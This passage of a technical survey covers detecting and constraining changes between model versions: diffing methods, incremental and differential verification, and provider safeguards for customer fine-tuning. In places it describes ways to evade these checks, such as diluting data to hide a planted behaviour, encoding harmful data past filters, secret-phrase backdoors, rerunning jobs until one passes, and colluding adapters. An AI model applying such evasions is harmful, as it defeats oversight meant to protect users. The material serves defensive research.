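Diff Mining requires both versions to use the same tokens. It also needs their logits, so someone who receives only finished answers cannot use it. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) studies two methods that need only the answers. Both start by giving the two versions the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a clustering program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group in a sentence such as "the new version gives more risky advice". In the other method, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder reads all the answers, and the researchers look for features that are active more often on one version's answers.

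Each hypothesis was checked on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appeared at all. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the behaviour appeared more strongly in the version that the hypothesis named. Both numbers are reported because a single score could be the same for a rare behaviour that always comes from the new version and a widespread one that is barely more common in the new version. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice had 100% accuracy and 3.4% frequency, so the behaviour appeared on about 17 of the 500 prompts.

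The two methods' hypotheses scored about the same on accuracy, frequency and how interesting the graders found them. The plain language model gave broader descriptions, while the autoencoder was better at small details such as particular words and symbols. For example, the language model found that one version uses tables to organise information, while the autoencoder pointed to the pipe and hyphen characters that make up the tables. Only the plain language model detected that the financial model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

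This study doesn't show that language models can replace crosscoders or activation differences, because its autoencoder read the models' answers, not their internals. The table of agent grades above is evidence against replacing them, since fifty prompts achieved much less than the difference readings. But an agent's fifty prompts are far fewer than the thousand pairs of answers that Kempf's group used, and none of these studies tested both approaches on the same models with the same budget.

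A second test model was a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this by comparing answers, though both reported real side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers. When Kempf and colleagues went back to the data, they found that the model had never stated the assumption in response to their prompts. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

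### Rebuilding the difference from known parts

A list of changed features or words does not show how much of the change it explains. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to measure this by rebuilding the change. They compared base models with "thinking" versions, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some thinking versions were trained with reinforcement learning and others by distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's written reasoning.

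First they used a small autoencoder to sort the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category they trained a steering vector that makes the base model do the same thing. Then they let the base model solve problems with limited help. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, the autoencoder decided which category the thinking model was using, and the researchers applied that category's vector to the base model. The share of the gap that this hybrid closes is

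(hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy).

Here are the results for three thinking models with 32 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Training of the thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |

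Across three sets of maths problems and four model sizes, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones. In the reinforcement learning case, the vectors acted on only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. In tests on two models, choosing the category at random cut the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and using random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

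These experiments supply some of the missing evidence on reinforcement learning. If it mostly teaches a model when to use abilities the model already has, an inspector's description of those abilities in the old version should stay useful, though the inspector would have to check again which situations lead the model to use each one. After distillation, the new version may have abilities that the old description doesn't cover.

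This conclusion is tentative. The hybrid depends on the thinking model to flag every disagreement, so it does not show that the base model can reason well alone. All the tests used maths, and the reinforcement learning started from base models and trained little besides problem-solving. Venhoff and colleagues also concede that their vectors may be bad at capturing what distillation changes. An unexplained remainder means the new version contains something the inspector's parts do not cover, but the method does not identify it.

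### When the training data are mixed

Most of these successes come from test models trained on a single topic. Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspected that this made the changes unusually easy to read, so they fine-tuned the false-fact models on 40,000 documents about the false facts mixed with up to 80,000 documents of ordinary web text. Adding just 4,000 web documents made the traces much weaker. With 40,000, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, and with 80,000, the steered answers were barely more similar to the fine-tuning data than ordinary answers were.

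The dilution also weakened the planted facts, most clearly in a small Llama model, where the trace vanished after the first 4,000 web texts. The comparison failed there partly because the facts themselves were weaker. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the traces faded but the facts held up better. Someone could therefore probably hide a behaviour from this method by mixing in ordinary text, though this would weaken the behaviour somewhat.

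Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution test with Diff Mining. It gave more relevant words and higher agent grades than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture, from no web text to twice as much web text as fine-tuning data, possibly because the Lens needs a strong average signal, while Diff Mining can detect small changes in the scores of unlikely words. So part of the failure on mixed data is due to the Lens, and better tools may recover more.

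Broad updates are harder to identify by comparing versions. *Narrow Finetuning* found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training, and only partial traces in models that others had adapted to a field such as medicine. A comparison of a base model with a chat model that had later learned a false fact revealed the false fact but hardly anything of the chat training. Late, narrow training can therefore mask a broader change that happened earlier.

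These results suggest that diffing is most useful for customers' fine-tunes, which are often narrow, and least useful for a provider's own releases, which combine many kinds of data. A bank's model trained on customer-service transcripts resembles the test models reasonably well. A harmful change in the provider's next general release, which doesn't resemble them, may be one of thousands of differences, most of them harmless.

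### Flaws that both versions share

Comparing two versions of a model doesn't reveal problems they share, including any that the first inspection missed. If both the inspected version and the new one give useful help with 2% of requests about nerve agents, the comparison will show no change. An auditor who relies on the comparison alone is therefore trusting the first inspection to have caught any shared problems, and that inspection may have used older and weaker tools.

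A change is harder to recognize when an update activates something the old version already contained, such as GPT-4o's toxic persona feature. Kassem and colleagues likewise made original models misaligned by adding the main feature from the emergently misaligned versions. Tests of the original models' ordinary answers would have found no problem. A comparison might then show only that an existing feature had become somewhat more active, and the developer would need to know what that feature does to see that the change is serious. This is a reason to keep the old version's weights and dictionary as well as its test scores.

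Developers also have to choose which earlier version to compare with. Suppose a tool detects a shift only when it exceeds 1 unit, and ten updates each move the model 0.3 units in the same direction. Comparing each release with the one before it would miss the total shift of 3 units, while comparing each release with the inspected version would detect the drift at the fourth update. But the list of differences from the inspected version grows with each release, and at some point reading it takes as much work as a new inspection.

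There is some evidence that developers use diffing on real releases. Kocher and colleagues cite a section on "logit diff amplification" in the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. This technique, which Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath described that year, makes a new version's rare behaviours more common so that testers can see them. It adds a multiple α of the difference to the new version's logits:

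logit = logit_new + α·(logit_new − logit_old).

Suppose the first word of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.1% in the new version and 0.001% in the old one, and the other logits are the same. The odds of that word have risen a hundredfold. With α = 1, amplification raises them by another factor of a hundred, to about 1 to 10, so testers would see the word about once in 11 attempts instead of once in 1,000. Choosing α is difficult because a value large enough to bring out a very unlikely word can also make the rest of the text incoherent.

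Outsiders have also diffed a commercial model. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. The preview used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. Nobody had documented these changes, and a count of the symbols in the answers confirmed them. However, the changes concern formatting, and the prompts came from everyday conversations not chosen to provoke harmful behaviour. Kempf's group advise against using such a comparison as the only safety audit, while Kocher's group recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps of an audit, to find leads for closer study.

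## Formal verification when a network's weights change

Most of the methods so far depend on a sample of texts. Formal verification instead uses a program, called a verifier, to try to prove that a network behaves acceptably on every input in some region. The proof applies to only one set of weights, so it is no longer valid after any update. Since about 2020, researchers have looked for ways to avoid redoing the proof from scratch.

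### What a verifier proves

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) defines a safety property as a network f, a set X of inputs and a set P of acceptable outputs. The property holds if f(x) is in P for every x in X, and any x in X whose output is not in P is a counterexample. In a common case, X contains every image that differs from a given picture by at most a small amount in each pixel, and P contains the outputs that give the picture its correct label.

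Much of this work uses networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take the tiny network

y = relu(2a − b) − relu(a + b),

where a and b lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that any output up to 2.5 is safe. The verifier can use bound propagation, which pushes ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

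1. 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, and a + b lies between 0 and 2.
2. After the ReLUs, both terms lie between 0 and 2.
3. y is therefore at most 2 − 0 = 2.

Since 2 is below 2.5, the property holds for every a and b. The bound is loose, because the true maximum of y is only 1. Bound propagation treats the two terms as if they could take their extreme values independently, but the first term reaches 2 only when a = 1 and b = 0, and the second term is then 1. This bound is enough to prove the property, but the verifier could not use it to prove a stricter claim, such as y ≤ 1.6.

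Branch-and-bound tightens the bounds by splitting the problem into pieces. If a is at most 0.5, the first term is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If a is at least 0.5, the second term is at least 0.5, so y ≤ 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The two pieces cover all the inputs, so y ≤ 1.6 for every input. When the bounds on a piece don't prove the property, the verifier searches that piece for a counterexample and splits it again if it finds none. The splits form a tree, with the whole problem at the root and the pieces that needed no more splitting at the leaves.

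Images have too many pixels for splitting the input region to be practical, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on the ReLUs. One branch assumes that a unit's input is positive and the other that it is negative, so the unit is linear in each branch. Splitting every unit makes the bounds exact, but n units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

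### Reusing the old proof

After a small update, the cuts that worked before will probably work again. Suppose training changes the 2 in the example to 2.05. The verifier can skip the root and start with the two old pieces, where the bounds are now 1.025 and 1.55, both still below 1.6. If the 2 had become 2.2, the second piece's bound would be 1.7, which is too high, and the verifier would have to cut only that piece again.

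Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool called IVAN that reuses the old network's proof to verify the changed one. The old proof is a tree of cuts that divide the problem into smaller cases. IVAN drops the cuts that helped little and favours the kinds that helped a lot. In the paper's small example, a proof from scratch takes nine bound calculations, starting from the old tree's leaves takes five, and starting from the pruned tree takes three.

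IVAN reuses the plan of the old proof but recalculates every bound with the new weights, so it cannot certify an updated network based on a result that no longer holds. If the update has broken the property, IVAN finds a counterexample, given enough time.

The researchers tested the method mainly on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. It was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, and 3.8 times as fast on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a factor of 43, because the tree had shrunk from 345 nodes to 28. Easy proofs became slightly slower because storing the tree takes some time, but they were quick anyway.

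IVAN's speed advantage shrinks as the update grows. With 16-bit rounding, it was 4.4 times as fast as starting again on one digit classifier and 3.2 times as fast on the deepest photograph classifier. With 8-bit rounding, it was 2.0 and 1.25 times as fast. In a stress test, Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to 2%, 5% or 10%. At 2%, IVAN was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast on all five networks. At 10%, it was slower than starting again on four of them, because the old cuts no longer suited the new network.

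They also proved how large an update can be before the old tree might stop working, for changes to the last layer only. The old tree still gives the same verdict if the size of the change is at most

margin / (‖C‖ · η),

where the margin is how far the old bound was from failing, C is the list of numbers that defines the property's output score, and η is the greatest length that an activation entering the last layer could have. This has the same form as the earlier calculation about refusals, where nobody could know which harmful request had the smallest margin. A verifier can find a safe value for the margin because it has bounded the outputs for all the inputs in X.

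Other tools reuse more of the old reasoning. DeepInc, by Yang and colleagues, checks whether the argument that closed each branch of the old proof still closes it under the new weights. They report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude for some properties that held both before and after the change. Where DeepInc was slower than a fresh proof, they found signs that a numerically small change in the weights had substantially altered the network's behaviour. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a successor to IVAN that also estimates how much further each branch must be split.

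Some recent work on reuse keeps the weights fixed. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) saves the combinations of ReLU states that a verifier has ruled out and applies them to later, narrower questions about the same network, which makes verification up to 1.9 times as fast. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses IVAN's stored leaves for a similar purpose. These methods speed up the first inspection, but a ruled-out combination depends on the weights, so it would need checking again after an update.

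### Proving a property for a range of weights

Someone who expects many small updates can try to prove the property for all of them in advance. The verifier replaces each weight with an interval and propagates bounds as before. In the example, if each of the four weights inside the ReLUs can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, the first term is at most 2.1 and the second is still at least 0, so y ≤ 2.1. The claim that y ≤ 2.5 therefore holds for every network in this range, and no update within it needs a new proof.

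Wider ranges eventually defeat the simple bound:

| Each inner weight may move by | Simple bound on y | True maximum of y | Is y ≤ 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes, and proved |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | Yes, and proved |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | Yes, but not proved |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | No, for some weights in the range |

At 0.6 the verifier can no longer prove the property, although it still holds for every allowed set of weights. The true maximum is 2.2, at a = 1 and b = 0 with the most unfavourable weights. If the verifier splits the range of a in half, it gets bounds of 1.3 and 2.4, and the proof succeeds again. So a failed proof after an update means only that this method could not settle the question with this much computing time. Only a counterexample shows that the property no longer holds. Even at 0.8, the actual update may have produced weights that satisfy the property.

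Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, used weight intervals on a network that adjusts its weights after every step while it runs. The network predicts a person's movements for a robot and has four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. They wanted a proof at each step that the predicted speeds and accelerations stayed within reasonable limits. They made the intervals five times as wide as the largest weight change in a single step, so that one proof could cover several steps.

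Verifying from scratch took 11.55 seconds per step on average. Keeping the old cuts reduced this to 3.9 seconds, and adding the intervals reduced it to 0.43. The verifier then covered 93.1% of the input region, compared with 93.7% from scratch. Either way, about 6% of the region stayed undecided, and a system that needs certainty would have to handle those inputs some other way. When the weights drift out of the interval, the verifier has to build a new one, but it can do so in the background. Wei and Liu found that the gain falls as the weights change faster.

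### Bounding the gap between two networks

Differential verification proves that the outputs of the old network f and the new network f′ differ by less than some ε for every input in a given region. Bounding each network separately and subtracting the bounds can greatly overestimate the difference. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, illustrate this with the functions 2.1x and 2x, for x between −1 and 1. Subtracting their separate ranges gives a gap of up to 4.1, but the real gap is never more than 0.1. They also tested two existing verifiers on a pair of identical networks. One ran for several hours without proving that the outputs were the same, and the other could not prove it in any amount of time.

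ReluDiff follows the gap itself from layer to layer. Suppose an update turns the example network into

y′ = relu(2.1a − 0.9b) − relu(0.9a + 0.9b).

Bounding the old output y and the new output y′ separately puts y′ − y between −3.8 and 4.1. Tracking the difference through the network gives a much tighter range. The input to the first ReLU has grown by 0.1a + 0.1b, which is between 0 and 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the first term has grown by at most 0.2. The second term has shrunk by at most 0.2. Therefore y′ − y lies between 0 and 0.4, and since y is at most 2, y′ is at most 2.4.

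For a network this small, a fresh proof would be just as easy, and its bound of 2.1 is tighter. But the gap bound can be reused for other properties. Any upper limit on y that the old network met with at least 0.4 to spare also holds for the new one, without a new proof.

ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 test properties, while no other tool proved more than 413. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) tightened ReluDiff's bounds. For a small network and a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers, bounding each network separately placed the difference in their outputs between −21.8 and 21.1. ReluDiff narrowed that range to between −3.1 and 2.6, and NeuroDiff to between −1.7 and 1.2. In the paper's tests, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times as fast as ReluDiff.

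A later tool, VeryDiff, represents the gap with zonotopes, geometric shapes that pass through linear layers without loss of precision. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) compared it with α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. On compressed networks that classify jets of particles from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast. In 2026, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* extended the method to check whether small changes in a network's input can greatly change its output.

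Teuber and colleagues also found that tracking the gap between two classifiers did not help to prove that they always choose the same label, and they argue that this holds for differential verification in general. Even a small gap can change the label when the two highest scores are nearly tied. For example, a shift of 0.02 can reverse the order of scores of 5.00 and 4.99. They had more success with a weaker requirement, that the networks agree on inputs where the classifier is sufficiently confident. Under this requirement, VeryDiff certified 327% more test cases than α,β-CROWN.

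Differential verification suits quantisation better than fine-tuning. Quantisation rounds a model's weights and is meant to leave its outputs the same, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change some of them. A proof for a fine-tuned model would therefore have to apply only to the inputs where nothing should change, and somebody would have to describe those inputs exactly. Differential verification also misses any flaws that the old and new networks share.

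### What stands in the way for language models

The networks in IVAN's 2023 tests had between 300 and 9,508 neurons. Faster tools have appeared since, but language models are much larger. Llama-7B, for example, has 32 layers with about 11,000 hidden units each, or some 350,000 in all. Each unit takes a separate value for every token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens involves about 350 million values. Speeding up a proof by a factor of 2.4 helps only when there is a first proof to reuse, and for a language model there usually isn't one.

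Bounds from weight intervals get looser as layers get wider. The earlier activation has 4,096 entries and a length of 20, so the absolute values of its entries can add up to 64 × 20 = 1,280. If every weight in the next layer can move by up to 0.001, each output could move by 1.28. If all 4,096 outputs move that far, the shift after only one layer has a length of about 82, four times that of the activation. An interval proof has to allow for every weight moving in its worst direction at once, although ordinary updates do not do this.

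Language models are also harder to verify because their attention heads multiply activations by one another, whereas a ReLU layer multiplies them only by fixed weights. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on such products. If x lies between −1 and 1, it puts x · x between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative. Earlier verifiers had the same difficulty with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. According to the survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), ReluDiff could not handle the products in these networks, so the designers of the tool DiffRNN used a solver for nonlinear equations instead. Many language models also use smooth curves in place of ReLUs, and splitting a smooth unit into two cases does not make it linear.

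The remaining obstacle is that nobody has a formal statement of what "safe" means for a language model, and faster computers would not remove it. A collision-avoidance network reads a few measurements, such as distance and speed, and scores a handful of manoeuvres, so an engineer can write X and P as inequalities. For a chatbot, X might be all requests for help with a nerve agent, in any wording or language, and P all answers that give no useful help. Neither is a set of inequalities. A developer could let another model judge the answers, but the proof would then be only as reliable as that model's judgments. Teuber and colleagues consider the problem of specifying what a network should do at most partly solved, and they note that equivalence with an older network is comparatively easy to state. But two versions of a language model can have similar scores for every next token and still give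 different answers, because each chosen token affects all the later ones.

### Proofs about adapters

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes an attempt to define a safe region around a fine-tuned language model. The researchers added rank-4 adapters to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and trained the adapters' 147,456 parameters for 30 steps on Wikipedia text. They counted a version of the model as safe if its perplexity stayed below 32.6, twice the 16.3 measured after that training.

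If perplexity changes by at most L for each unit of change in the weights, every version within a distance of

(32.6 − 16.3) / L

must be under the limit. The researchers proved that a finite L exists for this kind of model, but they estimated its value by nudging the weights and multiplying the steepest change they saw by a safety factor of 5. When they then moved the weights in 100 random directions, the eight violations they found outside the region were all more than 1.5 times as far out as its edge.

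This is progress on the mathematics of adapters, but it is weak evidence about safety. The result is a well-supported guess rather than a proof because L is estimated, and an untested direction may be steeper. Random directions also tend to do little harm, as the safety-basin experiments showed. Perplexity is a poor measure of safety, since an emergently misaligned model can write fluent and coherent text. A companion paper extends the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is close in size to models that people deploy.

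Other researchers prove facts about how an update was made. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof for adapter training, which convinces an outsider that the training was done correctly without revealing its private contents. The proof ties the original weights to a published fingerprint, so the outsider can be sure that only the adapter changed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that lets a customer audit whether a provider carried out a fine-tuning job as claimed. The researchers ran it on models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, with both adapters and full fine-tuning.

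Neither method shows that the resulting model behaves well. An honest, fully verified training run on insecure code could still produce a broadly misaligned model. The proofs could, however, help identify which updates an inspection claim covers. For example, a claim that an inspection carries over to low-rank adapters trained on bookkeeping records is of little use to an outsider who cannot tell whether a given update is one of those adapters. A proof of how the update was made could settle that, although someone would still have to test updates of that kind.

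## Constraining and testing a fine-tuned model before release

A provider that fine-tunes models for customers on its own machines does not need a proof of how an update was made, because it made the update itself. It can read the data, change how the training works and test the result before the customer uses it. Suppose a tutoring company uploads 5,000 worked maths problems, all harmless, and wants a model that solves similar ones.

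### Screening the data

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, as it stood in November 2025, the company's cloud service first checks each training file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a severity threshold, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

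The tutoring company's file would pass, as it should. But a filter like this can also pass data that make a model less safe. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reported that moderation tools did not flag a small set of examples researchers had used to undo a model's safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack in which Danny Halawi and colleagues encoded harmful data to get them past the filters. Training on ordinary maths problems can also weaken a model's refusals, and a search for harmful text won't flag those problems.

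Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the strongest effect on the weights do the most damage, and they used this finding to choose data. The gradient of an example is the list of weight changes that would reduce the model's error on it fastest, and its length, or norm, measures how hard the example pulls on the model. For a single next token, the pull on that token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. A chat model that usually answers in full sentences might give the one-word answer "positive" a probability of 0.05, so the pull is 0.95. If the probability were 0.9, the pull would be only 0.1.

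For each batch of training examples, their method works as follows:

1. Measure the model's error on every example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average, which leaves about 68%.
2. Compute the gradient norm of each remaining example and find the median.
3. Train on the fifth of the batch whose norms are closest to that median.

They fine-tuned three models on four harmless datasets in turn and measured compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench after each one. Data selection reduced average compliance from 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on a random fifth of the data gave 31.1% for Qwen and 31.9% for Llama, so using less data explains only part of the reduction. Average task scores were about the same for Llama and 1.8 points higher for Qwen, but the selection increased computation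 by 51%.

The method limits the damage but does not prevent it. Llama had complied with only 3.2% of these requests before any fine-tuning. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients lowered its compliance rate further, to 13.3%, but also lowered its performance on the tasks by 1.9 points. All four datasets were harmless. Because the method judges each example against others in the same batch, it might fail if a customer filled most of a file with the same kind of bad example.

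### Constraining the training

The provider can also change what the training optimises. Alssum's group treat refusing harmful requests as a first task, which the model forgets while it learns the customer's task. They adapted several methods from continual learning, a field that has studied this kind of forgetting for years.

They trained three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned the models with rank-8 adapters on maths problems, film-review sentences or programming tasks. Three of the methods add a penalty to the ordinary training error:

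- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds Σ (λ/2)·F_i·(θ_i − θ_i(safe))², where θ_i is a weight, θ_i(safe) is its value in the safe model, and F_i estimates how much the safety task depends on it.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) adds β·‖h(x) − h_safe(x)‖², which keeps the last layer's activations on the customer's own examples x close to those of the safe model.
- Dark experience replay (DER) adds λ·‖f(x) − z‖² for stored harmful prompts x, where f(x) is the model's current logits and z the logits that the safe model produced before fine-tuning.

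The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Compliance is averaged over three sets of harmful requests. Lisa is an earlier method that alternates between safety data and customer data while limiting how far the weights move.

| Method | Compliance, clean data | Compliance, 10% harmful data | Compliance, 30% harmful data | Maths score, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 24.8% |
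| EWC | 44.8% | not tested | not tested | 23.8% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 59.9% | 20.4% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 19.6% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 22.0% |

EWC limits changes to the weights, but even a small change in the wrong direction can undo a refusal. LwF uses harmful prompts only if the customer supplies them. DER directly protects the model's answers to harmful requests. It also stores the safe model's scores for every possible next token, which hold more information than the text of the refusal. SafeInstr, an earlier method, only mixes refusals into the training data. When 10% of the training data was harmful, compliance with harmful requests was 5.8% with SafeInstr and 2.3% with DER. The stored scores therefore probably help, though most of the gain comes from simply replaying safety data.

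LwF's compliance rates in the three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%) are the same to one decimal place on clean data and on data with 10% harmful examples. This may be a copying error, so its apparent resistance at 10% needs confirmation, especially since its compliance rate rose to 55.6% with 20% harmful examples.

DER lowered the maths model's score by 2.8 points, or 14 of the 500 test problems. It also led to more refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful. After training with 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of these prompts, compared with 1.3% for the ordinary fine-tune. A pharmacy might be more likely than a tutoring company to notice these refusals.

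Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Static Models* that replay usually raises a privacy problem because it keeps old training data. Here the stored prompts belong to the provider, and there are only 250 of them. If each refusal were 200 tokens long, the logits over Llama-2's 32,000-token vocabulary would take about 3 gigabytes.

Safe LoRA, which Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no safety data. It treats V, the aligned model's weights minus those of its unaligned base, as a record of what safety training changed. In layers where an adapter's update BA points too far from V, the method replaces it with C·BA, where C is a projection onto the directions in V. In Alssum and colleagues' tests with 10% harmful data, Safe LoRA kept the highest maths score, but compliance was still 24.4% for maths and 72.4% for film reviews.

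Peng and colleagues, whose formula for drift showed how shifts in early layers can grow, limit weights and activations together. They run harmful prompts through the aligned model and collect the activations that enter certain layers. They then build a matrix Π that keeps only the directions in which these activations barely vary, and project each weight change:

ΔW ← ΔW·Π.

For a harmful prompt with activation h, Π·h is close to zero, so the update adds almost nothing to the output. In the earlier example, an update raised a request's compliance score from −4 to +6. With this projection, the score would stay near −4 if the request resembled the prompts used to build Π.

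The limit on activations uses a sparse autoencoder. Peng's group pick out the features tied to refusal, record their values z_baseline on harmful prompts, and train on

L = L_task + λ·‖z_current − z_baseline‖²,

averaged over a batch of those prompts. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the share of unsafe answers, averaged over three tasks, was 10.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Task accuracy did not fall. Mistral-7B was harder to protect, at 24.2% compared with 64.5%. The method is also sensitive to training settings, because the unsafe share rose from 35% to 68% as the researchers increased the learning rate to 0.0001. A provider that relied on it would have to control the learning rate as well.

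The two groups' results are hard to compare because they used different versions of Llama-2 and different judges. With Lisa, Alssum's group found no harmful compliance after fine-tuning on clean maths data. Peng's group found 26.3% harmful compliance, and Lisa cut the maths score from 70.8% to 34.3%. Each group also found its own favoured method best. Both found that explicit constraints preserve most refusals, which is more reliable than either ranking. Both tested mainly direct harmful requests, on models with at most 9 billion parameters.

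### Testing the result

The provider can then test the fine-tuned model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, the company checks each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, self-harm instructions, propaganda and hate. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many answers fail. It also advises customers to run their own evaluations. Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model, scores the answers for the same four kinds of harm as in the data check, and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful answers is too high. Microsoft stores only the verdict, so a later auditor could not tell from the record whether a model had passed easily or narrowly.

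AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions automated tests that can fail a fine-tuning job if the model's responses conflict with the policies of the original model's developer, but it gives no test categories or thresholds. Amazon may also run classifiers on the inputs and outputs of fine-tuned models in use.

None of these documents describes any inspection of the model's internals, although the provider has both versions and could compare them, for example with the activation-difference method.

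A fixed set of test prompts can miss a problem by chance. If a model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of the relevant prompts, a test with 200 of them has a 37% chance of finding none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 600 prompts. More prompts do not help if a customer has trained the model to misbehave only after a secret phrase. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that in such an attack both the data and the model may look harmless to anyone who does not know the phrase. The types of prompts matter too, since emergently misaligned models can pass a test that consists only of harmful requests.

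Results also vary between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models and two datasets. Harmfulness scores differed between models trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. A customer could exploit this by repeating a job until a model passes. If one run in five passes, five runs give a 67% chance of at least one approved model. Telling customers which categories failed helps honest customers fix their data, but it also helps attackers adjust theirs.

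Providers can also change their tests. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that a dataset which had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same seed and settings. The reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again.

Moderation during use covers some of these gaps because it checks real conversations, including those that contain a trigger. A classifier that reads only text does not depend on the model's weights, so fine-tuning does not invalidate it the way it can invalidate a probe. It can still miss subtle or encoded harm.

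### Combining approved adapters

Many services keep one base model in memory and load a customer's adapter when a request arrives. Some users also add several adapters together. Two adapters that each pass the provider's tests may fail them when combined.

The request in the earlier example has a compliance score of −4. If adapter 1 and adapter 2 each add 3, the model refuses with either one alone, at a score of −1, but complies with both, at +2. Averaging the two adapters instead of adding them would leave the score at −1, but a real network has many layers, so even averages need testing.

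The attack in *Colluding LoRA* (2026) exploits this kind of combination. In tests with two adapters, the average rate of harmful compliance was at the base model's level with either adapter alone, but high with both loaded. Because the attack was deliberate, it does not show how often adapters not designed for an attack cause problems together. But to rule out such problems, a provider with 100 approved adapters would have to test 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

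Merging a safety-trained model with its fine-tuned successor also gives mixed results. Alssum and colleagues tried a method called MagMax, which, for each weight, keeps whichever model's change is larger. On maths, harmful compliance fell from 66.0% to 16.0%, still well above DER's 0.5%. On programming, it fell from 46.4% to 9.3%, but the coding score dropped from 20.7% to 14.6%.

Adapters can work better in combination if someone designs them for it. *Palette* (2026) describes adapters that each relax refusals in one domain for authorised users. Each adapter is also trained to reproduce the original model's activations on other domains, so its effect there is close to zero. The researchers can then add several adapters without retraining, and they report that this also holds for domains they did not train on. A provider could impose a similar condition on its customers' training jobs, but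 not on adapters that strangers trained elsewhere. The simplest precaution is to load only one adapter at a time.

### Who can require these checks

The provider can require all of this when the model's weights never leave its machines. As Stanford HAI explains, customers of closed models have no direct access to the parameters, so they cannot skip the safety replay. Peng and colleagues say their method applies only to open models because it needs the weights, but a closed model's developer has those weights and could use it.

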